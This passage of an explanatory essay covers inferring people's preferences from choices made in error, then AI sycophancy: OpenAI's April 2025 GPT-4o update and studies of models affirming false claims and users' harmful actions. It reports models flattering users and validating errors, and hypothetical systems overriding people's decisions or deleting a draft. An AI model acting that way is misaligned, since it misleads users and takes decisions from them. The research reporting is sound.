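If a friend asks for orange juice and there is none in the refrigerator, you might bring lemonade because you think they would want it if they knew. Arbital compares this with two people who would need argument or self-knowledge, rather than a simple fact, to change what they want. One wants revenge on the Capulets, and a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations could change their mind. The other wants to outlaw green shoes and believes the motive is goodness of heart. If they could see a printout of their own emotions, they would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green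 shoes and would drop the idea.

Reflection can therefore correct errors that new information about the outside world leaves in place. It can reveal that two of a person's wishes contradict each other, that a simpler plan was possible given what they already knew, or that they are wrong about their own motives. In all these cases their ends may stay the same. The avenger's case may be different because, while part of the long talk is about consequences, another part may persuade them to stop valuing revenge for its own sake.

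That last change is the hardest to check. Anyone can open box B to see whether it contains a diamond, but if Fred spends ten years thinking and emerges with different ends, no comparable test shows whether he has understood something or merely drifted. Reaching the same ends by several routes would be some evidence that he has understood something. Railton hopes to get from an ordinary person to their fully informed self through a series of small changes in belief, each with a fairly definite effect on what they want. He grants that this works only if the order of the changes doesn't matter, which he calls "a big 'if'". If the order does matter, two equally well-informed Freds could want different things without either having made a mistake.

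Arbital compares agreeing on coherent extrapolated volition to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but can still agree to settle it by experiment, or to let an AI with sound rules of inference work it out. The comparison fits Fred's diamond well but the avenger less well. The electron has the same mass whichever method the scientists choose, but what the avenger ends up wanting could depend on how long the talk lasts and who does the talking. An AI has a stronger case for correcting someone's factual mistakes than for acting on a prediction of what they would want after reflection. It can instead offer people arguments and time to reflect for themselves.

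To work out what a person would want if they knew the facts, an AI also has to separate what the person values from what they believe. The comment about the bleach assumes that an AI can do this, and its author expects any accurate model of human decisions to be very messy. The separation looks easy in Fred's case because he says he wants a diamond. An AI that had only watched him choose box A would have to work out why he chose it.

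## Inferring what someone wants from choices made in ignorance

*Inverse planning* works out what a person probably wanted from what they did. It reverses ordinary planning, which works out what a person should do from what they want and believe. A closely related family of methods in machine learning, called *inverse reinforcement learning*, infers a *reward function*, which plays the role of utility in economics.

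Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists and machine-learning researchers independently developed much the same mathematics for inferring preferences from choices. Economists have used it to estimate the preferences of Danish car buyers, in order to predict the effect of tax rates Denmark has never tried. In the largest published application Rawat and Rust know of, researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. Recommendations based on those preferences improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

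Both fields usually assume that people choose well given what they believe. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) point out in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* that most methods of inverse reinforcement learning also assume that people are right about what their actions will do. Suppose a driver avoids a fast road because he thinks it is still closed for repairs. A system that assumes he knows it has reopened can explain his detour only as dislike of the road. It then recommends more detours, and he may never find out that the road is open.

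### How ignorance becomes a false preference

People don't always pick the option they think best, so these methods usually include some randomness. A common rule, called *softmax*, makes better-looking options more likely without making them certain. In the notation used earlier, where $V_p(a)$ is the expected utility of act $a$ under the person's own beliefs, the probability of choosing $a$ is

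$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\alpha V_p(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\alpha V_p(b)}}$$

The sum runs over all available acts. At $\alpha = 0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\alpha$ grows they get closer to always choosing the act they think best.

Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and Fred values a diamond at 2 and a piece of glass at 0. If he knew that box A held the glass and box B the diamond, he would pick box A only about 12 per cent of the time. Someone with the opposite tastes would pick it about 88 per cent of the time. If Fred picks box A without knowing what is inside, a system that assumes he does know, and initially treats both preferences as equally likely, will assign a probability of about 88 per cent to his preferring glass. If he makes the same mistake with three pairs of boxes, the odds that he prefers glass rise to about 400 to 1.

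Fred's false belief biases every choice in the same direction, so each new observation makes the system more confident in a false conclusion. If his mistakes were random, more data would correct the error, because he would pick the diamond most of the time.

### The walker and the closed noodle shop

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a model that allows for such mistakes. In their example, a person looks for lunch by walking through a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store.

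Alice sets off on foot along the shortest route to the café, but goes into a donut store on the way. Beth walks a longer route that avoids that store and eats at the café. Neither path makes much sense for a perfectly consistent person who knows the area. If Alice wanted donuts, she could have gone to the donut store's nearer branch, and if Beth wanted the café, she could have taken the shortest route.

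Temptation could explain both paths. The model uses *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward $d$ steps away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its value, and a larger $k$ means more impatience. People who discount like this may take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Alice is *naive*, meaning she doesn't foresee that the donuts will look better than the café once she is near them. Beth is *sophisticated*, meaning she foresees this and walks around them. Alice's weakness of will therefore includes a factual error about what she will do.

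Now suppose the noodle shop on Beth's longer route is closed. She may have wanted noodles, found the door shut and settled for the café. To allow for this, Evans and colleagues give each walker a belief $p(s)$ about facts such as whether the noodle shop is open. Walkers update this belief by Bayes' rule when they see something relevant, and they choose each step by the softmax rule, using their belief instead of the truth.

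A complete description of a walker, $\theta$, then consists of their belief, their utilities, whether they discount and in which way, how strongly they discount and how randomly they choose. The model scores each description by

$$P(\theta \mid \text{path}) \propto P(\text{path} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

$P(\theta)$ is how plausible the description was before anyone saw the path. Evans and colleagues treat all values within set limits as equally plausible. $P(\text{path} \mid \theta)$ is how likely a walker who fits the description would be to take that path. A computer works through a large grid of descriptions, multiplies the two numbers for each and rescales the results so they add up to one.

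The result is a *joint* probability distribution, which gives probabilities to combinations of belief, taste and impatience. Beth's path is evidence of her taste for noodles only if she thought the shop was open. If she knew it was closed, she could have walked the same way whether she loved noodles or hated them. The model therefore raises the probability that she both wants noodles and thinks the shop is open. If that combination is right, someone who wants to help her should tell her that the shop is closed, or find her another one. If she was avoiding donuts, that information is useless to her, and a map of routes without donut stores would help more.

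### What human judges inferred

Evans and colleagues compared the model's inferences with those of people who saw the same paths. In the first experiment, 120 people saw two trips suggesting that the walker preferred the café, and they knew that the walker had accurate information. They then rated four explanations of a new trip on a scale from 1 to 3. They gave the highest ratings to the explanations that Alice had given in to temptation and that Beth had avoided it.

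The second experiment removed the earlier trips and the assurance that the walker was well informed. People wrote their own explanations, 31 for a path like Alice's and 40 for a path like Beth's with the noodle shop closed. One person wrote that the walker had been heading for the noodle shop, found it closed and ended up "settling for vegetarian cafe". For Alice's path, people often suggested that the walker didn't know there was a nearer donut store. The model and the judges agreed on the three leading kinds of explanation for each path, and both ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation. Temptation explains either path only if the utilities fall in a narrow range. If the donuts were too appealing, Alice would never have headed for the café, and if they weren't appealing enough, she would have walked past them.

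In the third experiment, 50 people saw one walker make three trips. The walker went to the donut store twice and the café once, taking Beth's longer route to the café. Counting choices, or using a method that ignores temptation, would suggest that the walker prefers donuts and that the café trip was random. The model put the probability that the walker preferred the café at 0.59, because the long detour is hard to explain unless the walker was trying to resist donuts. Similarly, 54 per cent of the human judges thought the walker preferred the café.

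Evans and colleagues present these last two figures as a match. But they put the margin of error on the human figure at 7 percentage points, so the judges may have been evenly split. The judges may also have disagreed with one another as much as they agreed with the model. Still, if people simply inferred preference from frequency, few would have chosen the café, so the result counts against that idea.

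All three experiments use human opinion as the standard. The walkers were drawings, so they had no real tastes against which to check the model or the judges. Evans and colleagues said that finding a better standard was a priority for later work.

### One choice, two explanations

The model could distinguish between explanations of a walker's lunch choice only because it started with assumptions that limited what walkers could be like. Fred's choice shows how little we can infer from behaviour alone. Suppose he values whichever object he wants at 2 and the other at 0.

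| What Fred wants | What he thinks box A holds | What he picks | What a helper should give him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | Glass (correct) | Box A | Box A |
| A diamond | A diamond (mistaken) | Box A | Box B |

In both cases, box A has an expected utility of 2 for him and box B has 0, so the softmax rule gives him an 88 per cent chance of choosing A. Watching him choose again under the same belief doesn't help distinguish the two cases.

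Opening the boxes in front of Fred seems to reveal what he wants. He will still pick box A if he wants glass, and switch if he wants a diamond. This experiment is a version of Hume's test of the fruit. It is a good test, but it assumes that Fred sees what is in the boxes and acts on it sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show how much depends on such assumptions in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

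They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $f$, which is everything that turns wants into behaviour, including false beliefs, biases and limited foresight. The person's behaviour is then $f(R)$. Even an observer that knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, including after someone opens the boxes, cannot recover $R$. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because a planner can produce that behaviour regardless of the reward function. They use an earlier theorem to show that if a system acts on its guess about $R$, some reward function will make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

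Scientists often choose among theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and find that favouring simple explanations makes the problem worse. Some of the shortest explanations are absurd: that the person wants nothing and just behaves that way, that they want at each moment to do exactly what they are doing and always succeed, or that they want to do anything else and always fail. Each needs only a few lines of code beyond a description of the behaviour.

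A believable explanation of a real person's choices needs far more detail. For example, irrelevant numbers can change how much people will pay, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A programmer would have to specify that difference and thousands like it. Every believable explanation also has an alternative of about the same length, in which the person has the opposite preferences and consistently acts against them. In this alternative, Fred hates diamonds and reliably takes the box he expects to dislike more.

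They acknowledge gaps in their argument. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could make the sensible explanation the shortest. They also only conjecture that sensible explanations are long, and support this with psychology and the failure of past attempts to find a short one. The claim about mirror images doesn't depend on that conjecture, since reversing both the wants and the planner is a short operation in any ordinary language.

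A milder ambiguity exists even for people who know everything relevant and plan perfectly. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that many reward functions produce identical behaviour because the difference between them depends only on the person's situation. A system that confuses two of these still predicts the right choice in the setting it observed. The ambiguity about Fred is more serious because a helper who picks the wrong explanation gives him the wrong box. A forum post on the Armstrong and Mindermann result, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, calls such explanations "prediction-identical", meaning that no later observation can change their relative odds.

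Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker hand. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he has the two remaining tens. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident play that he has the tens. The two desires are exact opposites in this hand, but either one makes calling reasonable when paired with the matching belief. If Alice wants to flatter Bob, she is probably mistaken about his cards, since the tens are unlikely, and her call will probably win his money.

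Someone who could inspect Alice's reasoning, and tell what each part of it represented, might see whether she was estimating from the cards or from Bob's manner. They could also watch her play a hand in which she knew his cards. Most people would be satisfied with that. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from people's everyday success in reading one another that people must share *normative assumptions*, such as that someone who can see the cards will usually act on them. Developers have to build these assumptions into an AI because it cannot get them from observation alone.

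Correctly separating people's preferences from their mistakes creates another danger. An appendix to the paper considers a system that can take over a person's decisions. If the person is less than fully rational, the system gets them more of what they want by overriding them than by leaving them alone. The formal model has no term for a person's interest in deciding for themselves, so it includes no reason against overriding them. A developer who trains a system to identify which of our choices rest on mistakes also has to specify when it may act on that knowledge.

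### Learning how people go wrong

A developer might learn people's biases from data instead of specifying them in advance. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. People commonly underestimate how long tasks will take, so the student probably wanted to finish on time. A system that treats every mistake as random cannot distinguish this student from one who overestimated the work and hoped to finish even later. A system that assumes the wrong bias can do worse. If it attributes the missed deadline to impatience, it may infer that the student enjoys writing all night and delete the draft so that they can do it again.

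Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people plan, then used it to infer what those people wanted. They needed extra assumptions to avoid the impossibility result, so they assumed that each person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the system knows the person's goals in some of the tasks or that the person is close to a perfect planner.

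The twelve simulated people moved around small grids with rewards and hazards. They had different biases, and half of them also made random slips. Shah and colleagues scored each method by how much of the available reward a perfect planner could collect using the goals that method inferred.

| Simulated person | System assumes perfect planning | System assumes only random slips | System learns the bias, some goals known | System learns the bias, no goals known |
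|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |
| Overconfident | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% | 86.7% |
| Overconfident, with slips | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 86.3% |
| Naive about temptation, with slips | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% |

Learning the bias does better on average, but much of the gain comes from cases of weakness of will. The overconfident person is wrong about a fact, because they expect their moves to go as planned more often than they do. For that person, learning the bias does almost no better than the better of the two fixed assumptions, though it does protect a developer who doesn't know which one to make. Without the starting assumption that people plan nearly perfectly, the method given none of the people's goals collected only 2.6 per cent.

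The network was also a poor planner. When the simulated person made no errors, an exact planning method collected 98.1 per cent, compared with about 87 per cent for the learned ones. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of flexibility and recommended combining data with what psychologists know about biases. Better networks may have changed that balance since 2019, but they cannot remove the need for assumptions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) restates the impossibility result and also relies on tasks whose rewards are known, but uses them to learn a direct mapping from behaviour to reward.

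### Inferring beliefs about how things work

Reddy and colleagues focused on one kind of factual error, false beliefs about what one's actions do. They first watch a person attempt tasks with known goals, and look for the beliefs that would have made those attempts sensible. They then use these beliefs to interpret what the person does when the goal is unknown.

One simulated user had mixed up the controls, so the button they thought would move them left actually moved them down. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumed that they understood the buttons and inferred the wrong goals. Given the learned model of the user's beliefs, the same method inferred the goals accurately. A method that estimated goals and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than this two-step method, which Reddy and colleagues point out is to be expected from the impossibility result.

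Even when the user's goals are known, several sets of beliefs may explain the same choices. With only one task, a belief that every button leads straight to the target could explain everything the user does. Reddy and colleagues avoided this by using many tasks with different targets and, in some tests, by assuming that the user's beliefs resemble the truth.

They also tested twelve people on *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Unassisted players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. By the method's estimate, their play would have been closer to ideal in a slower version of the game. For each button press, the assistant then inferred what the player expected to happen and took whatever action would bring that about in the real game. Each person played 45 rounds with help and 45 without, and some had the help first.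 With help, they landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7.

The improvement shows that the inferred beliefs were useful, but not that the players held them. A person who understands the physics perfectly but has slow reactions would also play as though the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues mention a similar possibility, that people may know how a system works but cannot plan with everything they know.

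The assistant also didn't correct the players' error. Its help resembles Yudkowsky's option of secretly moving the diamond into the box that Fred has chosen. Players agreed more strongly that they understood the physics of the game when they had help (6.00 against 4.58), but the assistant had made the controls behave as they expected. A lesson about gravity might be more useful than this help to someone who later has to fly without the assistant.

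### Language models and mistaken users

These early methods needed a programmer to list the possible beliefs and goals. A language model can supply many of them from general knowledge. *AutoToM* (2025), for instance, uses one in an automated form of inverse planning to judge how likely a belief is, given what a person has seen. Users of chatbots and coding assistants also usually say what they want done, which gives the system more information than a path through a grid would, though the request may still contain the user's mistake.

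*BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a programmer whose program fails with a message that a package is missing. The programmer asks an assistant to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, which has its own set of installed packages. Reinstalling the package would fulfill the request but wouldn't fix the error.

Ruan and colleagues examined real conversations with coding assistants and judged about 47 per cent of users' instructions incomplete or incorrect for the underlying task. The assistants noticed the problem and adapted in 19.1 per cent of those cases. In most of the others, they followed the instruction literally or only asked for clarification. Neither figure measures false belief alone, since an instruction can be incomplete because the user left out a preference. A clarifying question may also be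 the best response when the assistant cannot tell a mistaken user from one with unusual wishes.

For a more controlled test, Ruan and colleagues used a language model to write 390 cases about software, education, culture and personal preferences in which a user's request rests on a mistaken belief. In one condition they just asked a model to help. In the other they told it to infer the user's beliefs and background and use them in its answer. This instruction raised the average solution score by 13.04 points for GPT-5.6-Sol and 11.61 for Qwen3.8-27B. The models could apparently infer more about users' beliefs than they normally used.

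Qwen3.8-27B was also the main judge, so its own score deserves some caution, although human experts largely agreed with the judge on a sample of 300 answers. A more basic limit is that all 390 users are mistaken. A model that always suspects error would be right to do so every time here, but in ordinary use it would keep correcting people who know what they are doing. To measure that, a test would need pairs like the two Freds, in which an informed user and a mistaken one make the same request.

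*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the method to choices made by language models. The researchers instruct the models to have certain priorities, so they can compare the inferred preferences with the instructed ones, which wasn't possible in the experiments on walkers. Estimating preferences and decision errors together predicted new choices better than assuming that the models followed their instructions perfectly. But the inferred preferences sometimes differed from the instructed ones. The paper leaves open whether the models had failed to turn the instructions into choices or the statistical model was wrong, because good predictions don't show which explanation is correct.

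Several recent systems ask people for better evidence of what they want. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) deals with people who overlook something while showing a robot how to do a task. Ordinary methods treat whatever people overlook as something they don't care about. This robot asks for another demonstration with attention to the neglected feature, and gives that demonstration more weight when learning about that feature. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) chooses questions that reveal a user's unstated goals when the user may understand the task differently from how the system models it. The method has performed well on standard planning problems, but its developers were still planning to test it with real users.

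A question such as "What do you think is in box A?" would distinguish the two Freds, if he answers honestly and knows what he believes. It also leaves the decision with him. The robot in *MindHelper* (2026), by contrast, says nothing about a person's false belief until the belief gets in the way. When David can't find an apple because he is wrong about where it is, the robot fetches it from the refrigerator. This spares people constant correction, but it works only if the system can tell that they are stuck. Fred would give no sign of needing help, because he is happy with a piece of glass that he thinks is a diamond.

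The same problem arises when people rate an AI system's work, because their ratings depend on what they believe it did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes modelling those beliefs too.

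## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: training on approval

Ratings like these helped to train an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. It made the model so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI explained what happened briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and more fully on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was behaving badly. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

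### How approval entered the training

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a chatbot's answers with several reward signals. These measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it.

Among other changes, the April update made better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of its users and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI considers this signal useful in general, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback sometimes favoured agreeable answers.

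Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but such changes can still fail in combination. Suppose the original signals score an accurate answer 3 points above a flattering one. Adding user feedback shifts the scores 2 points towards the flattering answer, and so does a second change. Either change alone leaves the accurate answer ahead by 1 point, so each looks harmless when developers test it separately. With both changes in place, the flattering answer leads by 1 point, and training pushes the model towards it.

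OpenAI knows what it changed and what its tests showed, but it is less sure what caused the sycophancy. It calls its explanation an "early assessment" in which each change "may have played a part". Neither account reports retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would show how much that signal mattered. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

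### Why the update passed its tests

Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour.

- **Offline evaluations**, which run a model on prepared test questions, generally looked good. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.
- **A/B tests**, which give the new version to a small number of users, suggested that people liked it.
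- **Expert testers** had mixed impressions. Some said that the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

OpenAI released the update because users had responded well to it, a decision the company later called wrong. Its A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they shared a weakness with the new reward signal. If people approve of an answer for a bad reason, training teaches the model to give such answers, and the model then scores well in the A/B test for giving them. Expert testing was the only check in which someone judged whether the behaviour was good, rather than whether users liked it.

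OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the A/B results look good. It also planned an opt-in early testing phase for users and said it would announce even small updates, along with their known limitations.

In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That helps with mistakes that people eventually discover, which is also the reason for collecting ratings after the outcome is known. It doesn't help Fred if he never learns that his diamond is glass, because he stays satisfied.

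### Flattery and factual error

OpenAI describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It doesn't say how often the model endorsed a false statement. Flattering someone by calling their dull poem a masterpiece is different from agreeing with a factual error, such as telling them they are right to take antibiotics for a cold. One answer can do both, as when a chatbot praises a business plan that rests on the wrong costs. The incident is mainly evidence that training on approval can produce flattery, and other studies are needed to establish whether it also rewards factual error.

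Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had already looked for both. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on four tasks:

- The assistants commented on arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems. They were more positive when users said that they liked the text and more negative when users said that they disliked it.
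- After an assistant answered a factual question, the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Assistants often apologised for correct answers and sometimes replaced them with wrong ones. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.
- Users suggested a wrong answer while saying that they were really not sure. This reduced accuracy by up to 27 per cent, with the largest fall in Llama 2.
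- Users asked for an analysis of a famous poem and named the wrong poet. The assistants could name the right poet when asked, but often repeated the user's mistake without correcting it.

Reconsidering an answer when someone challenges it can be sensible. The poems are clearer evidence of sycophancy, because the assistants had the right information and went along with the error anyway.

### Whether raters reward mistakes

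To find out whether human ratings encourage this behaviour, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public set of ratings that Anthropic had collected. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful they were and how well they matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a model of the raters' choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \beta_i \phi_i\Big)$$

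Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\beta_i$ measures how much raters favour that feature, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns the sum into a probability. The model correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of choices that were not in its training data, about as many as a much larger reward model trained on the same data.

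Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which response a rater chose, though not always the best. No single feature changed the probability of that choice by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers. The analysis covers both users who were right and users who were wrong, so it cannot show how raters treat users' mistakes in particular.

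A second experiment compared persuasive answers that agreed with one of 266 common misconceptions against answers that corrected it. The reward model used to train Claude 2, which was trained on both human and AI judgments, scored the agreeing answer higher than a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. This was partly because it favoured fuller answers, and the bare corrections gave no explanation. It usually scored explained corrections higher than agreeing answers, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45 per cent of the time.

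Human raters also usually preferred the corrections that came with explanations, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The raters didn't necessarily hold the misconceptions themselves, and they couldn't look anything up. The agreeing answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts.

For roughly half of the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model scored a false answer above a truthful one. The researchers had told a model to be sycophantic and had it write 4,096 answers to each misconception. A judge that always preferred the truth would still have had to choose a sycophantic answer for about 25 per cent of these misconceptions. The reward model chose one for about 75 per cent.

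More training on approval did not always make sycophancy worse. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers from an ordinary assistant made the assistant less likely to adopt users' wrong answers or repeat their mistakes about poems. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, biased feedback and repeated mistakes became more common. Some sycophancy was present before that stage, so ratings cannot be its only source.

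### Agreement with people who are right

Raters who prefer answers that agree with the user may be rewarding accuracy, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three sets of human ratings with this possibility in mind. HH-RLHF, which Sharma and colleagues had used, comes from paid workers playing the part of users. Chatbot Arena collects votes from real users, and Community Alignment has raters in five countries. A language model judged how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was sound. It matched the majority of human judges in 92 per cent of the 299 examples checked.

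The table gives the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Factual and valid | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Factual and contested | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Moral or interpersonal and invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

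Raters favoured agreement in all three sets, but only weakly, and in two of them most comparisons were between equally agreeable answers. On factual matters, raters favoured agreement more when the user was right than when experts or evidence were divided. The high figure for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena is an exception to this pattern. The results count against the simple explanation that models flatter people because raters generally prefer flattery.

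Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest another way ratings could produce sycophancy, even if raters judge every answer correctly. If most users in the data are right, raters can reward agreement for good reasons, and the model may learn the general rule that agreeing earns reward. It then also agrees with users who are wrong. To prevent this, developers would need to include enough mistaken users in the data as well as find better raters.

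They also tested AI raters, which score answers against written criteria. They looked for values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a rater favour sycophantic answers, then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with criteria that emphasised or suppressed those values. After 1,000 training steps, emphasising these values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them. Values chosen at random had effects in both directions, so whether replacing people with AI raters makes a model more sycophantic depends on the criteria those raters use.

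### Wanting the truth and recognising it

People do ask for accurate answers. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed the instructions that 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote for an ideal AI. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49 per cent, followed by friendliness and helpfulness at 23 per cent.

They also checked 50 of the participants' conversations with language models. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases the user picked the answer with the most mistakes. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show how someone who asks for truth can still reward an error they don't notice. Most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented book titles attributed to real authors.

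Users' existing beliefs also mattered. An expert on Italian comics questioned a model until they caught it inventing facts. Another user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the correct answers as propaganda. The thumbs-down button records a rating from either user in the same way, but the expert's would have helped training, while the vaccine sceptic's would have taught the model to give worse answers.

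### Approval of one-sided advice

The largest recent experiments on users' approval concern personal advice, where there is often no fact to check. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested eleven models on three sets of messages for *social sycophancy*, which means affirming a person's actions, views or self-image. If someone says, "I think I did something wrong", a model that replies "You did what's right for you" disagrees with the statement but affirms the person.

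On general requests for advice, people endorsed the asker's actions 39 per cent of the time. The paper reports that the models' average was 48 per cent higher. This appears to mean percentage points, because The Decoder puts the individual models 38 to 55 points above the human figure. If so, the models endorsed about 87 per cent of actions on average.

The second set came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers used only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models affirmed the poster's behaviour in 51 per cent of them. The third set described harmful actions, including lying and forging a signature, and the models endorsed 47 per cent of them.

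In three experiments, 2,405 people read or discussed advice about a conflict, and some talked with a model about a real one. They rated sycophantic advice about 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality than advice that disapproved of their actions. They trusted the sycophantic model more and were 13 per cent more willing to use it again, though it also left them more convinced they had been right.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers who train on immediate satisfaction, or want people to keep using their product, have little reason to reduce sycophancy. The experiments had no neutral condition, so they compared approval with disapproval and don't show how people would rate a balanced answer. They also didn't test whether people prefer false statements of fact. But participants often called the sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest" when the models had only echoed their views.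 This is a factual error about the models, and some of the participants' approval may have depended on it.

### Agreement with false claims in late 2026

Recent models are fairly good at rejecting well-known falsehoods. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on eleven vaccine myths. All the models consistently rejected the myths, even when the user claimed to believe them firmly, though their answers to such users were harder to read. These myths are widely documented, so the models' training data includes many corrections of them.

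For a 2026 paper in *Scientific Reports*, researchers at the University of Arizona gave models 100 false statements, such as that a square has five sides, and repeated some of them up to 50 times. Financial Express reports that the share of statements the models affirmed ranged from about 0.08 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 12.3 per cent for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the 100 at first, but accepted 18 after 50 repetitions in the same chat. In 34 of 100 sequences, it alternated between accepting and rejecting a statement.

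That study also tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek-R1. All seven models are old by the standards of late 2026. Kelley reports in *Study*, the university's press release, that all seven were more vulnerable on obscure topics. Four of them corrected every error when the researchers gave them a second chance. The wide gap between GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows that language models do not inevitably agree with repeated falsehoods.

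Arguments may be harder to resist than repetition. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chen and Lee (2025) tried to mislead models about exam-style questions over several rounds of persuasion, after which GPT-4o's accuracy was only 27.32 per cent. They also found increasing sycophancy in newer open models, so progress up to 2025 was uneven. In *Stuff* (2026), a researcher who pressed chatbots to accept falsehoods about films and novels found Claude the most resistant, followed fairly closely by Grok and ChatGPT, with Gemini and DeepSeek further behind.

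*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) cites sycophancy scores from Anthropic's own report on a current model, Claude Opus 5.5. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and its predecessor, Opus 5, averaged 1.77, each over roughly 4,000 automated tests. The scale combines excessive agreement with excessive praise and apology, so the scores don't show how often either model agrees with false claims.

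Information about the user can still make models more agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages that invited inappropriate agreement. Adding a profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of such agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Earlier conversation that revealed a personality also raised the rate, even when the personality was someone else's. A long passage of unrelated analytical text lowered it slightly. These results support OpenAI's suspicion that memory can make sycophancy worse.

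These studies use different questions, kinds of pressure and scoring, so nobody can combine their results into a single trend. Most researchers also test models through a programming interface, and *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that they almost never test the chat applications people use. Those applications can add a memory of the user and a system prompt. The system prompt was the first thing OpenAI changed when it tried to make GPT-4o less sycophantic.

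## What an agreeable chatbot does to a false belief

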